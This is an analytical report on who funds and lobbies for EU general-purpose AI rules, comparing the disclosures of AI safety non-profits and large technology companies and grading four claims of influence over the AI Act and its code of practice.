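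Organizations supply all of the information in the register themselves, except the data on Parliament's access badges and the Commission's meetings. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a presentation for journalists, warns that sanctions are weak and some of the data implausible. It gives the example of MCC Brussels, a think tank it calls far-right, which operated without registering or naming its funders. Corporate Europe Observatory complained, and the register's secretariat opened an investigation.

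The main risk is misreading the figures for money. Companies and trade associations report what they spend on lobbying the EU, but since September 2021, organizations that call themselves non-commercial have instead reported their total worldwide budget for all activities. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database run by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, calls comparing the two side by side "factually misleading".

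A non-profit's total budget is still useful as an upper limit on its lobbying spending. If a company spends more than that on lobbying, it has the larger lobbying budget, but if it spends less, it is unclear from these figures which spends more.

Interface's income is far larger than its declared lobbying costs. Its accounts, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, show income of about €2.37 million for 2025. Germany has its own lobby register, which also records non-profits' lobbying costs. Interface's entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), puts these at €30,001 to €40,000 for the same year, less than 2% of its income. That figure covers lobbying of the German parliament and government, not work in Brussels.

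### The Future Society in 2023

LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces that organization's EU register entry as it stood in September 2024. The entry gives a total budget of €1,990,992 for 2023 and names five donors. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl run LobbyFacts.

| Donor | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% |
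| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% |
| Remainder | €69,992 | 3.5% |

According to the same entry, sponsors of The Future Society's annual conference provide 10 to 12.5% of its yearly revenue, which would be roughly €200,000 to €250,000. The remainder looks too small to include this money. Perhaps some of the five donors were also sponsors, or revenue was higher than the budget. The entry identifies the sponsors only by type, including companies and law firms. Each pays about 1% of the budget, or €20,000.

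Naming a donor doesn't always identify who provided the money. The entry gives no owner for DALHAP, the largest donor, and no information about Laidir beyond its name. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages funds for other donors, so someone else may have chosen to fund The Future Society. Another donor, the McGovern Foundation, helped pay for a research fund of more than $10 million alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Safety philanthropy and AI companies therefore sometimes pay for the same things, though this doesn't make the foundation's gift to The Future Society company money.

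The Future Society declared four lobbyists, who together worked the equivalent of two full-time jobs. They included its executive director and its director for European AI governance, and they spent those hours on research and interviews as well as advising officials.

The entry lists seven high-level meetings with the Commission, but two are almost certainly the same August 2022 conversation about foresight, listed under two portfolios. The other five were all about the AI Act, and three of them took place in the last months of the trilogues. The first of these three was on 6 October 2023, nine days after The Future Society published its three-tier blueprint, and the second was on 23 November, five days after France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation. That is good access for a small group, given how few such meetings civil society had in 2023.

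The list doesn't show what anyone said. It also covers only commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, so it would miss most contact with the lower-ranking officials who organized the code.

### The Future of Life Institute's endowment

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Financial Statements* for 2025, which an outside firm audited, show spending of $46.2 million. Of this, 58% went to grants to other charities, 13% to marketing and communications, and 11% to payroll. An earlier version of FLI's finances page put its 2024 spending at $17 million, about half of it grants. Excluding grants, FLI's spending more than doubled in a year, from under $9 million to over $19 million.

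The Lightcone Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $45.2 million, or 99.6% of FLI's revenue. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board, and FLI names Lightcone as its main donor in the German Lobbyregister. But the current version of FLI's *Finances* doesn't mention Lightcone. It names Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency programmer, as the largest donor "by far" and says that funds "functioning as an endowment" covered most of the year's costs.

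The two accounts fit together if Lightcone holds the endowment. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile in a database for fundraisers, lists a $162.6 million grant from FLI to set up Lightcone. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, which can't be right, since FLI's grants that year totaled $26.7 million. Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation*, based on tax filings, shows that Lightcone already had $147.7 million in 2022. So Lightcone, FLI's biggest donor, is probably paying out money that FLI gave it earlier, most of which presumably came from Buterin. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts his 2021 gift at $665.8 million.

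This arrangement gives some support to FLI's claim to independence. Buterin made his gift without conditions and has no role in decisions, and FLI can operate on that money without having to please new donors. But this also means that no outside donor can easily correct FLI if it goes wrong. FLI accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Neither its accounts nor its finances page shows how much it spends on EU policy.

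Tallinn's case is more complicated because he is both a past donor and one of FLI's five directors. On its earlier page, FLI named him as the exception to the rule that donors don't influence its positions. On the current page, FLI puts this more gently, saying he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. FLI takes no money from Anthropic, but readers of its work on AI companies should know about his investment.

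### The Centre for Future Generations, Interface, SaferAI and Pour Demain

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) spent €7.28 million in 2025 and took in €5.58 million. It covered the remaining 23% of its spending from reserves. CFG's *Funding principles* names the foundations Dreamery and Tanka as the source of its seed money and a third foundation, Powoki, as a source of general support. Dreamery's money came through Steven Schuurman, who co-founded CFG and chairs its board. Dreamery has also supported pro-climate and pro-European political parties, though CFG takes no money from parties.

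The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) publishes its supporters' names but not the amounts they give, so outsiders can't calculate their shares. In its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), CFG says it would "ultimately" like no donor to provide a majority of its annual income and expects this to take time, which suggests that one donor still did. In its Dutch charity filing, *Standard form publication requirement*, CFG gives a figure that the EU register doesn't require: €939,563 for lobbying and advocacy in 2025, or 13% of the Dutch foundation's expenses. The real share could be higher, because most of the remaining expenses are entered as "gifts", and the foundation pays for its Brussels office through donations.

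Interface is the most open of the four about individual grants. Interface's *Financial Transparency* gives an amount and a purpose for each of its 2024 funders. The amounts add up to about €2.7 million, well above the €1.86 million of income shown on the same page, probably because some of the money was for later years. As shares of the higher total:

- The Hewlett Foundation provided about 22%.
- Luminate, a foundation set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, provided 13%.
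- Germany's federal commissioner for culture and media also provided 13%.
- Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, provided 8%.

The only money earmarked for AI governance was €32,000 from the Carl Zeiss Foundation. Unrestricted money must have paid for much of Interface's work on the code, but it is impossible to tell from the funding list which funders provided it. Interface accepts no more than 5% of its budget from any one company and says it generally refuses money from companies directly affected by its work.

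SaferAI discloses the least of the four about its donors. Adam Gleave, who awarded it a grant through the funding website Manifund, wrote that "for various reasons" it couldn't publish a full list of its funders. SaferAI told him that they were institutions and individuals "from the wider AI safety space", and that it might disclose more in private. Withholding names can be reasonable, for example if a donor wants to avoid other applicants. But when SaferAI rates companies, it gives them no credit for practices they don't disclose.

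One of its funders is publicly known. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants that evaluators recommended Tallinn make. The recommended amounts were $336,000 for The Future Society and $311,000 for SaferAI, of which $111,000 depended on other people's donations. Tallinn is therefore connected to three of the six organizations. One of the three, FLI, also provided 18% of another's budget. When these groups support the same measure, an official should be careful about counting them as three independent opinions.

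Pour Demain, CFG and Interface are not on Tallinn's list. Switzerland doesn't generally require non-profits to publish accounts, so readers depend more on what Pour Demain declares voluntarily or in the EU register. They can check Interface's declarations against its filings in Germany, and CFG's against its filings in the Netherlands.

### Company spending and American donors

In February 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 162 large companies and trade associations that together spent €343 million a year on EU lobbying. According to Euronews, this was 13% more than a year earlier. The count covers banking, energy, chemicals and agriculture as well as technology, but Meta and Microsoft were among those declaring the most. They spent an average of €2.1 million each, slightly more than The Future Society spent on all its work in 2023. FLI and CFG have total budgets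 above that average, but these cover much besides lobbying, so they don't show whether either organization spent less than the average on lobbying.

Think tanks also receive company money. In 2025 the news outlet Follow the Money traced about €350 million in funding for Brussels think tanks and found that at least €115 million, about a third, came from the United States, according to a summary by The Good Lobby (2025), a group that campaigns for more transparent lobbying. Google, Microsoft and Meta gave more than €7 million in 2023, a small part of the total, so most of the American money must have come from other sources, including private foundations.

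The Future Society and FLI are American non-profits. The Future Society's register entry gives the same Boston address for its head office and its EU office. At Interface, three American foundations (Hewlett, Coefficient Giving and Open Society) provided about 35% of the money listed for 2024, close to Follow the Money's average. CFG's best-documented backer, by contrast, is Dutch.

Experts told Follow the Money that such funding could let American political and commercial interests influence EU decisions. The worry is reasonable in general, and some European think tanks have received letters from US authorities warning them against events on gender or diversity. But it does not fit the code of practice well, because American donors were supporting groups that wanted strict rules for American companies while the US government was asking the Commission to withdraw the code.

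### The effective altruism criticism

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many prioritize preventing disasters that could kill huge numbers of people, including disasters caused by AI. Coefficient Giving is the movement's best-known large funder. Tallinn's 2025 list includes $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

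Critics say that this money has tilted AI policy towards hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported for MLex, in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, that their risk agenda had "increasing sway", and that this could affect how the office regulates companies. He contrasted that agenda with an older tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights.

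Tallinn's 2025 funding round suggests a tilt away from fairness. The round had three panels of evaluators. The fairness panel recommended $1.8 million, about 5% of the $34.3 million total and less than the $2–4 million planned. The freedom panel, with the same planned range, recommended $14 million. None of The Future Society's grant came from the fairness panel, and only $4,000 of SaferAI's did. The imbalance looks smaller when measured by where projects applied, since about 42% of the money went to those that had asked the fairness panel to consider them.

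The same donors also supported institutions with ties to the code's drafters. In 2025 Tallinn's evaluators recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, where vice-chair Markus Anderljung had been deputy director, and $311,000 for vice-chair Marta Ziosi's Oxford institute. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records another $2.8 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Centre. These grants can't explain the selection of either vice-chair, because the AI Office had appointed both in 2024, but they do show how few funders pay for this field.

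The organizations reply that donors don't decide their positions. Interface says its funders have "no influence over the topics we choose". CFG calls itself "cause-neutral", and The Future Society says in its register entry that it represents only its own interests. Some of what the organizations have done also counts against part of the criticism. FLI's 2022 amendments would have required developers to address bias, and The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the rights groups' letter in the dispute over the code's risk list.

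These replies address the claim that donors give orders. Donors can also influence the field without giving orders, by choosing groups that already share their priorities. Those groups will then hire more people and write more papers than others. Even if every researcher is completely independent, the field as a whole will still lean towards what the donors care about. The strongest version of the criticism is therefore about the small number of donors, which an editorial independence policy can't address but more funding for work on discrimination in general-purpose models would.

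In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) instead accuses AI executives of talking about the end of civilization to distract politicians from current harms and to portray themselves as the only people able to control the technology. He points out that the executives who called for a pause in 2023 didn't pause. He also notes that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction that September and praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later.

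Some executives may well have benefited in this way. But the theory that talk of catastrophe was meant to protect companies from regulation is hard to reconcile with the history of the GPAI rules. Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied against the duties that safety groups wanted, and talk of catastrophe helped to produce the part of the Act that applies most directly to these companies.

The claim about the AI Office is harder to judge. A "link" to effective altruism can be anything from a former job with one of its organizations to attendance at a conference. The safety unit also enforces a chapter with four risks that providers must assess, all of them potential large-scale dangers. It therefore needs people who have studied those dangers, and many of them have received money from the same donors. The unit's first known investigations concerned actual break-ins. The AI Office as a whole also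 works on rights. In November 2026 the Commission published the office's draft template for assessing a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights, which the EU's rights agency had helped with, according to Uuk. A fairer test will come when the safety unit has to decide whether to pursue a provider that found discrimination in its model and concluded that the risk wasn't systemic.

### From lobbying to official posts

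Both leaders of the Scientific Panel have ties to this field. Nicolas Moës, the vice-chair, led The Future Society while the code was being written. He was probably one of the four, since the organization's register entry counts the executive director among its lobbyists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the chair, was an evaluator in Tallinn's 2025 round. He sat on that round's main panel, which recommended no funding for The Future Society or SaferAI, so there is no sign that he helped fund his future vice-chair's organization.

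Lisa Soder went from Interface to the AI Office, and Jimmy Farrell went from Parliament's staff to Pour Demain. SaferAI's advisers include Cornelia Kutterer, who used to run Microsoft's government affairs in the EU, and the former French minister Cédric O advised Mistral. Rights groups have also gained an official position. Laura Lázaro Cabrera will represent non-commercial members as co-chair of the Advisory Forum for two years, alongside a co-chair from a Portuguese AI company.

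The Commission could hardly fill a panel on advanced AI with people who had never worked for a lab, a university institute or a non-profit with views on the subject. But it can publish their past employers and funders, and keep them out of decisions that affect those organizations. Moës, for example, shouldn't advise on a request from The Future Society, but his tie to it is no reason to exclude him from assessing a model's hacking ability.

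The German register discloses more about such ties than the EU's does. Interface's entry lists five people who lobby for it and shows that one of them, Sven Herpig, had a placement at the interior ministry until March 2025. LobbyFacts can't show who runs The Future Society's EU relations, because the EU register's secretariat withholds the name under data protection law. The watchdogs who wanted the code's consultants to declare their ties to technology companies could reasonably ask the same of non-profits, and of the officials and advisers who come from them.

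## Testing claims of influence

Registers can show who paid an organization and which officials it met, but not whether it changed the law. That is hard to establish even with good records. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, distinguished three ways of trying: tracing a decision step by step, asking people who had influence, and measuring how much of what a group wanted ended up in the result. Each has shortcomings, so it makes sense to combine them. Five questions do this fairly well:

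1. Did the group make its proposal before the text changed?
2. Does the new text match the proposal?
3. Who else had proposed the same thing?
4. Do decision-makers or opponents confirm that the group mattered?
5. What would probably have happened without the group?

### What each check can show

Timing can rule out a claim of influence, because a group can't have caused a change that officials had already made. It is much weaker evidence in support of a claim, because almost every proposal in a three-year negotiation comes before some change. Publication dates can also mislead, since a group may have sent officials a draft months earlier.

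A match between a group's proposal and the final text is good evidence of influence only if it would be unlikely without the group. In an invented example, the chance that a group influenced a clause is 20% before comparing the texts, and its influence would produce a particular match 80% of the time. Finding that match raises the 20% to only 33% if it would turn up 40% of the time anyway, but to 83% if it would otherwise turn up 4% of the time. For the same reason, the code's 20-day search for testers is better evidence of influence by Interface and The Future Society than a general call for outside testing would be. A poor match doesn't rule influence out, because drafters rewrite what they borrow.

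A test of influence has to consider who else proposed the same text, because two similar texts can have a common source. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took most of its 2022 definition from the Slovenian presidency of the Council, so a later text resembling FLI's might have come directly from the Council. If ten groups propose the same clause and it is adopted, each can truthfully say that the law contains its proposal, and the groups may have influenced the law together even if none of them was necessary.

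**Confirmation** is most convincing when it is awkward for the person giving it, as when a lobbyist complains of losing to a particular non-profit. Praise from a friendly official is weaker evidence, as is a complaint from someone who wanted a different result. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for Parliament, thought model providers had won important concessions in the code. He knew the subject well, but he had also wanted a stricter code.

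**The likely alternative** is the hardest to judge, and a different judgment can reverse the result. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of lobbying success depend on whether researchers consider the "reversion point", which is what happens if negotiators don't agree. On an invented scale of strictness from 0 to 10, the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy wanted might score 2, the final Act 5 and Parliament's text 8. Anyone who wanted strict rules then lost three points if the realistic alternative was Parliament's text, but gained three if the alternative was self-regulation.

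Some organizations also get what they want without asking. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) uses a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organizations reported getting more of what they wanted, even when they lobbied little. The survey measured their perceptions and covered a different subject, but the same thing could easily happen with AI. A government that wants a national AI champion may protect a company before it lobbies.

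### Why people overstate influence

A non-profit has to persuade donors that their money changed something, and a grant application that says it was one of thirty groups asking for a change is unlikely to do that. Donors have to make the same case to their own boards and contributors. A donor that supports three organizations that worked on one clause may hear about the same success three times.

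Critics have reasons to exaggerate influence too. A watchdog's investigation is more newsworthy if the lobbying it uncovered worked, and a politician who lost a vote may prefer to blame lobbyists rather than admit that colleagues disagreed. Critics of effective altruism have a better story if its donors control EU policy than if they only fund papers that officials sometimes read.

An organization that claims success to its donors can also have an incentive to understate its influence in public. According to IAPP, when the code came out, industry groups largely called it too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Both sides may have been sincere, but complaining is also useful before the next round of negotiations.

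### What researchers have found

The best quantitative study examines what organizations wanted but not whether they achieved it. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation on its plans for AI. Respondents rated six worries about AI and the importance of six mandatory requirements, each from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings that the study's statistical model predicts for each type of respondent.

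| Respondent | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and their associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organizations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Tallberg and colleagues found that businesses responding to the consultation were less worried about AI and wanted laxer rules than other respondents, and that the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. But even businesses considered mandatory requirements important on average, so some binding law on AI was likely whatever any one group did. The study is of little help on the question of who should test a language model, because the consultation closed in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the bill, and its questions weren't about general-purpose models.

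Two master's theses look at influence more directly. Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, used computer-assisted text analysis to study influence through the public consultation, partly to avoid bias from interviews with lobbyists, who may exaggerate their influence. This method misses anything people said in private. Padeiro examined how Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied the Council. Because that study selected five large companies in advance, it can't show whether non-profits influenced the Council.

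The most detailed attempt to trace the GPAI rules is an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025). Wang compared four versions of the bill with company papers, meeting records and press reports to find out why lawmakers resisted Google and Microsoft until June 2023 but had given up several strict provisions by December. Wang attributes the change to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, working through the French and German governments.

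Wang considered three explanations for the small companies' success. They might have had better access, and Aleph Alpha did meet with members of the German government 12 times between June and November 2023. They might have used different arguments, but Wang found that both small and large companies warned about European competitiveness. Finally, officials might have trusted them more, but the evidence for this is indirect.

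The access argument is weaker than it looks. Wang found few records of large companies lobbying national governments directly, but Meta and Microsoft both sent governments papers that autumn. The bigger problem is that judgments of influence depend on the starting point. Parliament's text was much stricter than the Council's, so a compromise between them would probably have weakened it even without Mistral. The same deal looks like a success for supporters of binding rules when compared with the three governments' November proposal.

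Non-profits are also missing from Wang's list of interested parties, so the thesis can't show whether they prevented a weaker deal. Wang acknowledges that limited access to EU documents left gaps in the causal chain. The companies probably influenced the deal, since they had access at the right time and their governments took similar positions. But if Mistral wanted to escape the strict tier, it didn't succeed for long. By August 2024, according to estimates cited by Bommasani and colleagues, Mistral Large was one of eight models above the compute threshold.

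Bommasani and colleagues compared texts more systematically. They divided the final Act's general-purpose AI rules into 25 requirements and recorded whether each called for disclosure or some other action, which providers it covered and who received the information. They then coded Parliament's June 2023 text and Stanford's own December proposal the same way.

Like Stanford's proposal, the final Act has two tiers and nearly exempts some models. Both also dropped Parliament's specific reference to copyright from the training-data summary. But the Act lacks Stanford's provisions on access for independent auditors and on incident reports from people outside the company. Only one of the Act's GPAI-specific requirements involves public disclosure, which Parliament's text and Stanford's proposal had both emphasized.

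Comparing the AI Act with the Stanford researchers' proposal is a good way to check whether the two match, though the researchers were making the comparison with their own work. The comparison can't show that Stanford caused the similarities, since others had already proposed tiers.

Research on the code is at an earlier stage, and even the participation figures conflict. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of the people at the opening plenary, industry 21% and model providers 4%. The European Partnership for Democracy puts industry at nearly half of participants. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same people. The second may be a share of organizations, or may exclude individual experts, in which case the estimate of nearly 500 industry participants is far too high.

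The Commission holds much better evidence. In December 2025 the researcher Mateus Carvalho used the website AsktheEU to request participant lists, meeting records and submissions. The Commission asked Carvalho to limit the request to 15 documents, although it had hundreds of responses to each draft. For the third draft it had about 158 general forms and another 107 from the working group on risk assessment. Carvalho replied that 15 documents would be too few for useful research, and the Commission later sent 17 attachments. If the feedback forms become public, researchers could check which organizations asked for a measure before the chairs adopted it.

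### Four claims

The verdicts below use four grades. A claim is weak if other explanations account for the change at least as well. It is plausible if the group had a real opportunity to influence the text and the text is consistent with what the group proposed. It is probable if the group's influence is the more likely explanation for at least part of the change. It is shown only if decision-makers' testimony or internal papers connect the group to the change.

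| Check | FLI brought GPAI into the bill | The Future Society brought in the tiers | SaferAI brought risk estimation into the code | Large companies weakened the discrimination risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal came first? | Its legal text came after Slovenia's article but before France's | Yes, by 20 days | Its paper came after two drafts but before the third | Yes |
| Text matches? | Partly: duties for developers, but no notified body | Partly: compute and separate rules for models, but a different top tier | Partly: the same cycle, but no compulsory numbers | Yes, on one named risk |
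| Others proposed it? | ALLAI wanted duties for developers; some governments supported including GPAI | Google and Microsoft also wanted to focus on the most capable models | Other industries already did it, and Article 56 mentions probability and severity | The chairs' own criteria pointed the same way |
| Confirmed? | Politico called FLI effective, but no official has publicly credited its text | Commission meetings on record, but no public confirmation | No public confirmation from the chairs | Watchdogs blame the companies; the chairs gave other reasons |
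| Likely without them? | Yes, after ChatGPT at the latest | Some tiers, yes | Some estimation, yes | Possibly |
| Verdict | Weak for the subject; plausible for developers' duties | Weak for tiers in general; plausible for the use of compute | Weak | Probable for the March 2025 draft |
| Missing evidence | French presidency's papers and contacts from early 2022 | Spanish drafts from before 17 October 2023; notes of the Commission meetings | SaferAI's submissions and the chairs' notes on them | Minutes of provider workshops; what governments passed on to the chairs |

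Whether FLI brought general-purpose AI into the bill depends on whether that means adding the subject or adding duties for developers. Slovenia's article added the subject in order to exempt developers. FLI may have helped put the subject on the Council's agenda, but there is little public evidence of that. The case that FLI helped replace the exemption with duties is stronger.

Even without FLI, Parliament would almost certainly have taken up the subject in 2023. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January of that year, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein and colleagues. FLI's most likely contribution was therefore to the Council's position.

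The timing is consistent with influence by The Future Society, which met the Commission after publishing its blueprint and before the Spanish paper appeared. But tiers were an obvious answer to the complaint that Article 28b treated start-ups like Google. Using compute to define the tiers was a more specific choice, although The Future Society wasn't alone in proposing it. Wang reports that Microsoft's paper of 13 October, four days before Spain's, also proposed a compute threshold for "advanced foundation models". Microsoft could have taken the idea from The Future Society, from the negotiators or from its own engineers.

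SaferAI's claim is the weakest because risk estimation was already standard in other industries. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs listed AI governance literature, international approaches, industry best practice and the expertise of participants among their sources. SaferAI could have contributed through any of these except perhaps industry practice. Its submissions might strengthen the claim, for example if they contained an unusual measure that appeared in the next draft. The February 2025 paper can't settle the question, because SaferAI may have made the same suggestions to the chairs much earlier.

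The claim about large companies is stronger because Google and Microsoft made a specific request and the chairs granted it. The watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Better access makes influence more likely, but it doesn't prove the companies caused this change. Their papers went to national governments, and there is no public record of what those governments then told the chairs. The chairs also had their own reasons for the change, which they partly reversed in July.

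The evidence of influence by Google and Microsoft is better partly because watchdogs obtained their confidential papers. Nobody appears to have leaked what SaferAI or The Future Society told officials in private. These grades are therefore not a sound basis for concluding that companies generally had more influence than non-profits.
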